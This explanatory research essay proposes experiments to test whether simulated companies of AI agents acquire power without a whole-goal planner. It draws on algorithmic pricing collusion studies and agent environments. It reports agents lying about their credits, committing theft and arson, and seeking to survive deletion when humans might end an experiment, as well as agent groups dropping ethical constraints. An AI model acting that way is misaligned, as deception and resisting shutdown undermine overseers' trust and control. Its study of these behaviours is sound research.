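# Testing for unplanned strategic behaviour in simulated companies of AI agents

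## What the experiments test and which explanations compete

A simulated company is a set of AI agents that work for one firm inside a software environment. Each agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with a role, a memory and tools, and it acts over many steps. For example, it might read a message, check a stock level, place an order and act on the reply. One agent may do the firm's buying and another its accounts. The suppliers and customers can be software too, so a researcher can run the same company a hundred times, change one thing and see what else changes. Agents also run a few small real businesses, which researchers can compare with the simulations.

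Groups of agents can behave differently from their members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, set up AI consultancies and AI software teams and gave them 12 tasks. The groups were better than single agents at achieving the business goals but worse at following the ethical rules that developers train into the models. In the transcripts, the researchers found that some agents worked on a narrow part of the job and dropped constraints that applied to all of it, and that some well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

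That finding concerns lost constraints, whereas the question here is whether a company can find a new way of acquiring power when no agent in it plans for the company's whole goal. No published study seems to have tested this from end to end, though most parts of such a test exist.

A test for unplanned strategic behaviour must establish whether the simulated company contains a whole-goal planner, meaning any component that represents the firm's overall objective and chooses steps by their effect on it. Many simulated companies contain an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the firm's task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator is not necessarily a whole-goal planner, since it may only forward each job to the next free agent. Even a bookkeeping agent might be one if somebody pasted the firm's mission into its prompt (the instructions a model receives before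 it starts work).

An unplanned strategy is a pattern of actions that advances the firm's goal although no component chose the pattern for that purpose. A strategy is power-relevant if it increases the firm's control over resources, information, decisions or other parties' options, or if it makes the firm harder to correct. Formal measures of power exist, but this working definition is enough for the experiments.

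### A supplier with nowhere else to go

Suppose a firm sells kitchen mixers and buys the motors from a small manufacturer. Three of the firm's agents are relevant to this example, and none has seen the firm's overall objective.

- The purchasing agent has to lower the cost per motor. The motor maker offers a discount for volume, so the agent moves all of the firm's orders there.
- The contracts agent has to prevent late deliveries. It gets the motor maker to reserve capacity for the firm and to retool for a shaft that fits only the firm's mixers. The firm keeps its usual right to cancel at thirty days' notice.
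- The pricing agent has to keep sales up. Motors cost less now, so it cuts the price of the mixer. Sales rise, while rival brands that used to buy from the same motor maker sell less and order less.

After some months, the motor maker sells four-fifths of its output to one customer, using tooling that is useless to anyone else, under a contract the customer can end in a month. If the customer's purchasing agent asks for another ten per cent off, the motor maker can hardly refuse. Each step was sensible by the standard of the agent that took it, but together they gave the customer control over the motor maker's options.

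Suppose the same firm instead has an orchestrator told to maximise profit over five years, which works out that a captive supplier would be cheaper and assigns the three jobs accordingly. The orders, the contract and the price of the mixer could be identical. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a log of what the firm did to its supplier which of the two companies produced it. The researcher has to change the company's internal setup and see whether the supplier still ends up trapped.

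Another worry is that the first version may be plain luck rather than a strategy. That seems right if it happens once. It looks more like a strategy if the pattern persists because it works. For example, the request for ten per cent succeeds, the purchasing agent stores a note that large orders with one small supplier bring concessions, and next quarter it does the same to the firm that makes the bowls. The agent is still pursuing only its own target of cheaper parts, and no component has compared "make suppliers dependent" with other policies by their effect on the firm.

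### Does a route to power need a planner?

This may never happen outside a made-up example. On what I'll call the planner view, a new route to power can only come from a search for ways to achieve the whole goal, and that search needs something that represents the goal.

No published paper seems to argue this for companies of agents specifically, so the case must be built from how planning works. It has two parts.

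The first concerns the number of possible sequences of moves. If each of three agents has ten possible moves in a round, the company can act in a thousand ways per round and in $10^{12}$ ways over four rounds. Very few of those sequences leave a supplier trapped, and agents that choose moves without any idea of where they lead will try only a tiny fraction of the total.

The other part is about steps that bring a loss before a gain. Suppose the motor maker will retool only for a large upfront fee. The fee raises the cost per motor, so it counts as a loss by the purchasing agent's measure, but it might be the firm's best investment of the year. Only a component that can weigh the firm's later position against the immediate loss has a reason to pay it.

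The selection view holds that local rules, feedback and selection can be enough to produce strategic behaviour, without anything looking that far ahead. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the classic version for human firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm runs largely on routines, which are repeated patterns of action that involve several people and hold much of the firm's know-how. When results disappoint, the firm looks for changes close to what it already does. Firms with profitable routines grow and firms with poor ones shrink, so the profitable routines come to account for more of the industry. Nobody in a successful firm needs to know why its routines work. The account requires that firms vary in what they do, that their results depend on this variation, and that profitable practices are somehow kept.

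People on both sides can accept that planners find strategies and that blind steps sometimes work. They disagree about whether there is a path on which every step benefits some agent by its own local measure, and whether the company gets enough trials to find it. The mixer example is built to contain such a path, because the discount, the reliable deliveries and the extra sales each reward the agent that produced them. That makes it an easy case for the selection view, while the version with the retooling fee is a hard one. An experiment with only the easy version would do little to test the planner view's better argument.

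### The pricing experiment

The clearest evidence for the selection view comes from economics and involves programs far simpler than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market and observed what they learned to charge.

In the baseline market, two firms sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in every period. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give the values that follow from the baseline settings. If each firm maximises its one-period profit given the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22. This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. If both charge what a monopolist would, about 1.93, each earns 0.34, or 51% more. But a firm that drops to 1.47 while the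 other stays at 1.93 earns 0.37 in that period and leaves its rival with 0.12. So each firm has a reason to undercut, and high prices should not last unless something sustains them.

Each firm's program uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table. A row stands for what the two firms charged in the last period, and with 15 permitted prices there are 225 rows. A column stands for a price the program could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

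$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit earned, and $s'$ the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\delta$ (0.95 in the baseline) sets how much future profit counts. At first the programs pick prices at random. The share of random choices shrinks over time, and eventually each program always chooses the price with the highest estimate in the current row.

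Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. They treated a session as finished once neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. Their measure of the result is the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm at the end, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Zero means competition and one means a perfect cartel. Across the combinations the gain ran from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely it was 85%, which works out at some 44% more profit than under competition.

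High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because programs that have learned badly may also charge too much. To an economist, collusion means that firms keep prices high through a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. From a common starting price of 1.78, for instance, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut had been large or small. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the firm that made it, by 3–4% on average.

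They also removed the conditions that punishment needs. A program without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and a program that ignores the future is not deterred by the response. In both cases most of the gain disappeared.

| Condition | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms, baseline | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Demand that varies at random | 80%, or 70% with larger shocks |
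| A third firm that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Future profit counts for little ($\delta = 0.35$) | 16% |
| No memory of past prices | slightly above what the coarse price grid produces by itself (up to about 12%) |
| Trained programs with new partners, at first | about 20% |

The bottom row of the table matters most for the dispute about planners. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners and switched off random exploration, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So keeping prices high depended on the fit between the learned tables of two programs that had trained together, not on a skill that either program had by itself.

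Nobody had told the programs to collude. They could not exchange messages, had no prior knowledge of the market, and each received only its own firm's profit. If we treat the pair as the organisation, it largely achieved a goal that neither program represented, which was to keep both prices high. This result is among the closest in the literature to an unplanned strategy.

The parallel with a company is not exact. Each program's reward rose when the pair did well, so its local feedback carried information about the joint result. In the mixer firm, whether feedback carries that information depends on what the designer lets the agents see. If the purchasing agent never learns that the motor maker conceded on price, selection can't favour the behaviour that led to the concession.

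### Objections to the pricing result

Somebody who holds the planner view can answer that the programs did plenty of searching in this experiment, during training. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains that training takes this long because visiting each of the 3,375 cells twenty times requires 67,500 periods of random pricing, and the programs cannot learn to collude against a rival that prices at random. If prices change every hour, a million periods last more than a century.

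Frick then tried a newer kind of learning program, which adjusts its estimates for neighbouring prices together instead of one cell at a time. It could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the profit from undercutting was typically hundredths of a per cent. Frick also cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did.

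This objection does not refute the selection view, in which strategies emerge through repeated trials, but it shows that selection needs many of them. A company of language-model agents that runs for a few hundred steps gets far fewer than 50,000 trials, so a researcher who sees a clever strategy in the first twenty steps should doubt that feedback produced it.

Another criticism is that the outcome depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what the other prices would have earned. The first kind can end up near monopoly prices and the second kind at competitive ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains how such a gap can arise between very simple learners. If a program updates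 only its profit estimate for the price it charges, and nearly all its experience of the high price comes from periods when the rival charged it too, its estimate for the high price stays inflated. During a spell of low prices, the estimate for the low price falls until both programs switch back to the high one at about the same time, and the cycle repeats. The paper calls this spontaneous coupling. If the programs update their estimates for every price at once, only the competitive outcome remains.

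This kind of coupling needs no punishment, but the programs must change prices at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tested this timing requirement with programs that have no memory. Both firms changed prices together for 100,000 periods, then the simulation made them change prices at separate times. The programs ended up charging low prices most of the time.

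In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to an earlier paper by Asker's group that the difference lies in exploration, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the same group granted that learning programs sometimes settle on high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) restates their distinction. Collusion is genuine if reward and punishment sustain the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

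Den Boer and colleagues reran the original experiment with only two permitted prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, which made it possible to list every strategy. In 41% of 1,000 simulations, both programs settled on win-stay-lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. This rule punishes a price cut and then returns to high prices. Another 2.4% ended with both programs on a rule that punishes forever, and 3.6% with both on permanent low prices. The remaining 53% or so reached no equilibrium, though their prices may still have been high. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise finds that the most successful programs learn win-stay-lose-shift. The claim that programs "systematically learn to collude" is therefore too strong for the two-price market, but collusion in about two-fifths of runs is still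 substantial.

The evidence from forced price cuts is also disputed. Den Boer and colleagues show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same dip and recovery. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observe that price rises also set off aggressive price wars, which would be odd as punishment because a firm that raises its price does its rival no harm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) put Q-learning programs through five audits and found no punishment mechanism in any of them. It attributes the recovery after a cut to the pair's tendency to drift back to its usual prices after any disturbance.

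Calvano and colleagues had also noticed that drift. In 92% of sessions the pair returned to its long-run prices from every possible starting point. They argued that this was more than drift, because after a small forced cut both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, and a system that was only settling back should not overshoot. This is a fair point, but the price wars after price rises weaken it. The 2026 audits also showed that a punishment rule written by hand fits easily into the same table, so the programs could have stored a real deterrent but did not learn one. This detail seems especially useful to the planner view.

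Together, the papers are strong evidence that simple programs can reach and keep high prices with no planner for the pair. Whether the programs also learn to deter undercutting is contested, and the better results for that claim concern a minority of runs (41% in the two-price market, 36% with Frick's programs). The distinction may matter little for power, since the firms collect the extra profit either way. It matters a good deal for the planner dispute, because a scheme that changes what a rival can profitably do is a bigger discovery than a shared habit that happens to be profitable.

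The designers also influenced the results more than "without instruction" suggests. They included near-monopoly prices among the options and gave the algorithms a memory just long enough for punishment. Den Boer and colleagues even call the collusive outcomes pre-programmed. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, a degree of coordination that in a real market would suggest an explicit agreement. A simulated company in which every agent is a copy of one language model has the same weakness, because its agents may coordinate as a result of having the same training rather than adapting to each other.

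A Q-learning pricing program starts with no knowledge of its market, but a language model has already been trained on text about captive suppliers, cartels and exclusive contracts. It can reproduce a textbook tactic on the first day of a simulation, so the agents may not have learned the tactic from feedback. The same problem affects experiments in which language-model agents fix prices. Feedback also has a more limited effect on language models, because the model itself usually stays fixed during a run and results can change behaviour only through what the agents read and store.

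### Six explanations and four changes

If a run of the mixer company ends with a trapped supplier, there are at least six possible explanations. One component may have planned it. Several agents may each have had the whole goal and converged on the same idea. The agents may have copied a known business practice, or followed an instruction that somebody wrote into a prompt, perhaps without realising it. Feedback may have selected the pattern. Or the result may be due to chance.

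A researcher can make four changes to the company and rerun it. This method is called ablation, which means removing one component and comparing the results with those of the intact system. In the pricing experiment, the controls without memory and those that gave little weight to the future served the same purpose.

- **Remove the orchestrator.** The agents pass work to each other directly, or a fixed program routes it.
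- **Hide the goal.** Every agent keeps its own target, such as cost per motor, and loses access to the firm's objective, including copies in shared files and messages.
- **Neutralise the prompt.** The goal stays, but wording that hints at a tactic goes: "gain leverage over suppliers", or a role description that praises hard bargaining.
- **Cut off feedback.** The agents no longer see what their earlier steps achieved. Showing them results from an unrelated run is probably better than showing them nothing, because they then read the same amount of text.

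These predictions are tendencies that follow from what each explanation claims, and no published study sets them out together. Removing an orchestrator may simply make the company worse at everything, so a drop in the number of trapped suppliers is weak evidence unless the company still does its ordinary work about as well as before. More than one explanation can also apply at once. An agent may copy a tactic from its training and keep using it because it works, in which case cutting off feedback should reduce the pattern without ending it.

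A single column of the table is rarely enough to identify the explanation. If the supplier still ends up trapped without an orchestrator, that counts against the idea that the orchestrator planned it, but it fits nearly every other explanation in the table. Copying is the hardest to separate from the rest because it can persist through all four changes, so the researcher also needs a novelty baseline, a record of the strategies the model names or uses when it works outside the company. Timing also helps, because plans, instructions and copied tactics can appear in the opening steps, whereas selection needs time to build.

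| Explanation | Orchestrator removed | Goal hidden from all agents | Prompt neutralised | Feedback cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-goal planner | Strategy disappears if the orchestrator was the planner; otherwise it stays | Disappears, unless the planner can infer the goal | Stays | Still begins, but adapts badly to surprises |
| Several agents that each hold the whole goal | Stays, perhaps less well coordinated | Disappears, unless the agents can infer the goal | Stays | Still begins, but the agents coordinate less well |
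| Copying of known business practice | Stays if the other agents know the practice | Mostly stays, because a role such as "purchasing" can prompt it | Stays, or weakens if the wording called the practice to mind | Stays, and appears early |
| Instruction in the prompt | Stays if the instruction is in the other agents' prompts; disappears if only the orchestrator had it | Stays if the instruction is separate from the goal | Disappears | Stays |
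| Selection by feedback | Stays, perhaps more slowly | Stays, as long as local results still reward the steps | Stays | Does not build up over time |
| Chance | Same low rate | Same low rate | Same low rate | Same low rate |

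## Choosing or building the simulated company

Hiding the goal or cutting off feedback is informative only if the company could have trapped a supplier. Many simulated companies could not, either because they have no suppliers or because the simulation stops before any decision has had consequences.

The first design choice is which actions the agents can take. If the purchasing agent has a built-in "demand exclusivity" action, using it is not unplanned behaviour. An agent that can only order motors at a listed price, however, cannot trap anyone. Free-text messages and contracts let agents make moves that the designer did not think of, but they make the results harder to measure. A reasonable compromise is to give the agents a few general actions they can combine, such as ordering, paying and proposing a contract.

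Feedback is of little use to an agent that can't remember it. When the purchasing agent learns that the motor maker conceded on price, its notes are almost the only place it can keep that fact until the next negotiation.

Cycles of decision and result are a better measure of a run's length than days. For example, a simulated year with one contract per quarter gives the purchasing agent only three chances to use what it learned from an earlier contract.

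The firm can only gain power over companies that have some independence, so suppliers and rivals also need their own money and interests, and the ability to refuse. A motor maker with unlimited capacity, or one whose prompt tells it to accept every order, has no independence to lose. Finally, the designer must be able to show the firm's goal to some agents and hide it from others, which is difficult because many frameworks copy the goal into every plan and task.

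### From software teams to a year-long company

The first well-known companies of language-model agents wrote software. Chen Qian and colleagues released ChatDev in July 2023, and Sirui Hong and colleagues released MetaGPT a month later. In both, a user asks for a program, such as a small game, and agents with job titles produce it. ChatDev's agents work in pairs, talking to each other at each step of design, coding and testing. MetaGPT's agents follow standard operating procedures in which a product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design and engineers write the code.

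No agent has to manage these teams, because the framework's designers set the order of work in advance. The code that enforces this order is still an orchestrator, and the user's request reaches every role directly or through the documents. The larger problem is that the team has nobody to gain power over, since it has no competitor or supplier, and the project ends when the team finishes the program.

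TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues published in December 2024, has a more realistic office. It reproduces the internal systems of a small software firm, including its code store, shared files, project tracker and chat. An agent gets one of 175 tasks and can message simulated colleagues for help. It is a good test of whether an agent can do office work, but it runs one agent on one task at a time and then resets the office, so a successful habit cannot spread through the firm.

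Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, ran a simulated company for much longer. Their system, TaskWeave, covered a year at a software firm with 15 agents: a boss, managers and workers in three departments. The boss's yearly plan becomes quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, and then tasks for individual workers. The workers' results go into a shared store, and summaries of them shape the next round of plans.

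The researchers checked whether the work followed the assigned roles. An expert with over eight years of management experience set out how much of it each of the 11 worker roles should get, from 15% for the data analyst down to 5% for the frontend engineer. The researchers then compared the actual shares with this reference using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In its usual form it is

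$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tasks that role $i$ received and $q_i$ the share in the reference. It is zero if the two match.

How the work was distributed depended on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, tasks reached more of the roles, and each role's share was closer to the expert's reference. With GLM-4-Flash, some roles got far too many tasks and others were nearly idle, although the framework allowed a wider spread. This comparison measures which roles got the tasks, not whether agents stayed within their roles while doing them, and a different expert might have chosen different shares. All six models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

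Even so, a researcher should run the same check before any test of unplanned strategy. If one agent ends up handling purchasing, contracts and prices, it can see the whole pattern, and giving the three jobs separate targets achieves little.

The models also differed in how much of the planned work was finished. With Gemini, the company completed 82% of its monthly checkpoints on time and 93% eventually. With GLM, it completed 58% of its weekly checkpoints on time and 68% eventually, but produced no monthly plans clear enough to score. With Llama 3.1, neither the weekly nor the monthly plans were clear enough to score. These rates are probably too high, because language models did the scoring and their instructions allowed them to count a task as complete if someone had only started on its goal. When the researchers withheld status summaries and lists of finished work from the scoring models,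 the measured completion rate fell by about 50%.

TaskWeave has the memory and length that the earlier frameworks lacked, but it has a whole-goal planner at its centre, and every plan inherits its purpose from the one above it. Zhu and colleagues did not test it by removing components one by one, because they considered the parts too tightly coupled for that. The simulated outside world is also limited. The researchers injected events such as an interest-rate rise or a ban on moving data across borders, and the company adjusted its plans, but there were no suppliers or rivals to respond.

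### Fifty years in nine decisions

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) simulates a single firm from 1990 to 2040. The firm makes one major decision in each of nine technology eras. Three departments write memos, a "Red Team" attacks their proposals, and a chief executive decides what the company will become. A judge, which is also a language model, then describes what happened, scores the decision and adds lessons to a file called the Playbook, which the firm must use in every later era.

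There were four runs, all in late September 2026, and they differed in how the agents worked together.

- Run 001 used about 45 separate launches of Claude Opus 5.5. Each launch wrote one memo, board decision or judgment and started from shared files only.
- Runs 002 and 003 used a model called Luna 6. A single context, meaning one continuous body of text that the model reads, served for every role and for the judge.
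- Run 004 also used Luna 6 but gave each department and the Red Team its own lasting context. A central context wrote the briefings, made the decisions and judged them.

The firms in the first three runs changed their identity at all eight transitions between eras, whereas the firm in Run 004 did so only three times. Its Red Team set numerical conditions for every proposal, and the firm spent fifty simulated years on small manual trials without building a product. The firm got the highest average score in the historical eras because the scoring rewarded caution.

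Ghosh favours crediting both the separate Red Team and the Playbook, which in Run 004 held only lessons about how to test ideas. But the runs varied in several respects at once, and he warns that they are not a controlled sample. The later runs were probably exposed to the records of the first, since Run 002 reused some of its company names and ideas. Ghosh has specified a controlled comparison, with versions that lack the Playbook or the Red Team, but has not run it.

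In Run 001, the human operator also wrote a decision himself, after the service that approved new agent launches failed for about thirty minutes at the board meeting for 2020. He told the judge, which lowered the score because the Red Team had not taken part. The decision included a warning sign: a public model that could work from prompts alone and was at least ten times larger than an existing one. GPT-3, which fit that description, appeared five months later. Ghosh keeps the era in his analysis and marks it, but a test of unplanned strategy would have to discard the run from that point on, because a person who knew the whole goal and the outcome had chosen a step.

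The judge rated the firm higher for recognising the coming change than for choosing what to build in all 24 eras that it could compare with history, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1996, for instance, a memo in Run 001 proposed ranking search results by clicks, but the board chose an exchange for electronic business documents, which was closer to what the firm already did. This bears on the dispute between the planner and selection views, because it looks like Nelson and Winter's search near existing routines even though a board planned for the whole firm. However, the judge was the same model as the players in every run, and it rated the firm with hindsight.

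The Playbook also shows how a judge can become a planner through its feedback. The judge evaluates the entire firm and writes advice that every department must address. Removing the chief executive would leave that advice in place. In a suitable company, the purchasing agent would see figures, such as the price it paid and the date the motors arrived, and would have to draw its own lessons.

### A town of ten agents

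The best environment for studying power among agents is a simulated town rather than a company. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built it for *Emergence World*, with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Ten agents live there, each with a job such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. They keep memories, diaries and records of their relationships. Each starts with three credits, needs credits to recharge its energy and dies if the energy runs out. Agents can propose laws, new tools or the removal of another agent, and a proposal passes with 70% of the votes. Nobody assigns work, though a software administrator carries out proposals that pass.

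In the first experiment, the researchers ran five towns with the same rules and roles for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

- With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime, which the study defines as a punch, theft or arson. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour.
- With Grok 4.1 Fast, the whole population died within four days. The trade publication Verdict gives a total of 183 crimes.
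- With Gemini 3 Flash, all ten survived, but crimes accumulated throughout.
- With GPT-5-mini, all ten died and nobody ever voted.
- In the mixed town, three of the ten survived.

In 18 confirmed cases, an agent in the Claude town told others that it was out of credits and about to shut down when the ledger showed that it still had some. The agents had no tool for this and did it through ordinary speech, which is a good reason to let agents in a simulated company communicate in free text and to keep a reliable ledger for checking their claims. In the mixed town, a language model flagged 28 statements as deception, but the researchers could confirm only 12 of them.

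The role descriptions make it harder to show that the agents discovered a strategy themselves. The resource strategist has instructions to use resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals", and the intelligence specialist has to turn information into leverage. If either agent gains power over its neighbours, it may only be following its instructions.

### What the mixed town suggests

Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora, an agent that ran on Gemini, burned down Kade's home and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. An agent that behaves well among copies of itself may behave worse among agents that run on other models, so testing each agent alone is not enough to predict how a company of them will act.

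Well-behaved peers may also improve an agent's behaviour. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. But they also describe the Claude pair as living among a "high-violation majority", and the two descriptions can hardly both be right. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, so most residents behaved fairly well.

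Kade's three violations in 4,122 actions are a rate of 0.07%. If actions were independent, 1,826 actions at that rate would produce about 1.3 violations on average, and none in roughly a quarter of cases. Kade's clean record in the Claude town is therefore weak evidence by itself. The other nine agents there also had clean records, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all ten shared one history, so their records are not independent. Kade's violations were not independent either, because they were a response to one feud.

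The ten agents in a town cannot be counted as separate observations because they react to each other. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim hit back at once. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations. Grok agents might always end up there, or a quieter first evening might have led to a different town. A single run cannot show which is true. If two identical models each had a 50% chance of ending in collapse, running each one once would still produce one collapse and one survival half the time, which would look like a difference between the models.

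Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest contrasts, such as ten survivors versus none. But they give figures for only one representative run of each setup, and don't say how many other runs there were or how much the numbers varied. The much smaller shifts in the mixed town are therefore only suggestive.

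The company behind the experiment, Emergence AI, released a successor in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it had seven towns and lasted 16 days. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Some agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed that humans might end the experiment, agents looked for ways to survive deletion. Staged shocks are useful because the researcher knows when the pressure began. But Barkley doesn't say how many agents each town had or how many times each condition was run, so readers can't tell how often such behaviour occurs or which shock caused it.

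Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes the company as an enterprise AI startup, and Barkley says it helps small businesses build AI applications. On its own page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company argues that businesses moving to long-running agents need this kind of test. This interest is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent replication would be very useful.

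A more basic limitation is that a town, unlike a firm, has no product, customers or overall objective. Residents can gain power over each other, but researchers cannot test whether their combined actions advanced a goal that none of them held.

### How the environments compare

| Environment | Who coordinates | Who sees the goal | Actions | Memory and feedback | Length | Scarce resources and other parties | What it cannot test |
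|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev and MetaGPT | A fixed sequence of steps | All roles, directly or through documents | Writing plans and code | Within one project | One software project | No market or rivals | Power over outsiders |
| TheAgentCompany | Nobody; one agent does each task | The agent sees its task, and there is no firm-wide goal | Open: web, code and chat | None between tasks | One task | Simulated colleagues, no market | Strategies that build up across agents |
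| TaskWeave | A boss and managers | The boss, then everyone through inherited plans | Free-text tasks, plus tools for some agents | Shared results that shape later plans | One simulated year | Injected events, no active rivals | A company without a planner |
| Frontier Autolab | A chief executive | All roles and the judge | One free-text strategy per era | Lessons that the judge writes | Nine decisions over 50 simulated years | Capital and rivals exist only in the judge's account | Learning from local results |
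| Emergence World | Nobody; residents vote | Each agent has its own goal, and there is no firm-wide goal | Over 120 tools, free speech and new tools by vote | Lasting memories and visible results | Up to 15 or 16 days | Credits, energy and other residents | Progress towards a firm's hidden goal |

Two environments from later comparisons are closer to real business. One is the AI consultancy and software team that Anthropic researchers built. The other is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machines.

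### A minimum specification

No environment in the table has everything the test needs, and no published study seems to give a full specification. The requirements below are inferred from the gaps above. The mixer firm could meet them with three working agents, two motor makers and one rival brand.

1. Each working agent has its own context, target and notes. If one context serves for every role, as in two of Ghosh's runs, the designer cannot hide anything from one role alone.
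2. The suppliers and the rival have their own money and can refuse an offer. Each supplier starts with at least one other possible customer.
3. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, keeps the accounts and enforces the contracts.
4. The agents have general actions such as messaging, ordering, paying and signing or ending a contract. No action or role description names a way to gain power.
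5. The firm's objective is in one file, and the researcher controls who can open it. The part that routes the work is separate, so that removing it leaves the rest of the company running.
6. Results go to the agent whose decision produced them, as figures without advice. The researcher can block them or substitute results from another run.
7. A run has at least thirty cycles of decision and result. That number is a judgement, and a pilot should check whether the agents' notes actually change their later decisions.
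8. The market allows one route to power on which every step pays immediately and another that begins with a loss, such as the retooling fee.
9. The industry is fictional, and every run can restart from the same saved state. Live news, which Emergence World uses by default, would make two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the experiment.
10. The company has ordinary work to do, such as delivering mixers on time, so that the researcher can tell a lost strategy from a broken firm.

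Such a company can be cheap to run. TaskWeave's simulated year cost $17.84 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so a hundred such runs would cost about $1,800. Stronger models would cost more, but the mixer firm has far fewer agents than TaskWeave's fifteen.

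## Removing the orchestrator and every other holder of the whole goal

Deleting the mixer firm's orchestrator may still leave an agent that can plan for the whole firm. The purchasing agent may have read the mission in a shared file or worked it out from messages. If the contracts agent mentions that the firm aims to be the cheapest brand within two years, any worker that reads this can start choosing its steps by their effect on the whole firm.

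A group without a manager can still contain agents that could plan for the whole goal. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising agents, from a central coordinator to complete freedom, but gave every group a mission. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave every member of its leaderless teams the full task description. These designs suited both studies, which asked how well groups work, but they meant that any agent could plan for the whole goal.

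### Six steps down

A researcher can remove the planner in stages and rerun the simulated company after each stage. The sequence below is a proposal, not a published protocol, although some of its steps appear separately in earlier studies.

| Step | What the researcher does to the mixer firm | If the strategy then disappears, it may have depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed routing | Replaces the orchestrator with a program that passes each job from purchasing to contracts to pricing | The orchestrator's choices about who does what |
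| 2. Equals | Removes the program and lets the three workers message each other freely | The imposed order of work |
| 3. Local targets | Deletes the mission from every prompt, file and stored message | A worker that used the written mission |
| 4. Hidden firm | Withholds the company's name, total profit and market share | A worker that inferred the mission |
| 5. Private memory | Closes the shared notes, while each worker keeps its own | A plan or a lesson that the workers built up together |
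| 6. Work items | Replaces internal messages with forms for part, quantity, price and date | A plan, an argument or a lesson in free text |

One of Dochkina's arrangements resembles the first step. Agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it. They also chose their own roles. The mixer firm should not allow this, because a purchasing agent could make itself head of strategy, which would undo the step.

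The fourth step is easy to overdo. The purchasing agent must still see what it paid for motors, or the researcher has removed its feedback as well as hiding the firm. Outside parties can also leak the goal, so the suppliers' prompts should not contain the mission either. For example, a motor maker might congratulate the firm on its plan to become the cheapest brand, which would reveal the goal to the purchasing agent.

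The last step applies only to messages inside the company, and letters to suppliers stay in free text.

If the supplier still ends up trapped after all six steps, that is good evidence against the planner view. If the pattern disappears at step 5 or 6, both views can explain it, because shared notes and free text carry lessons as well as plans, and selection by feedback may need those lessons to spread from one worker to another.

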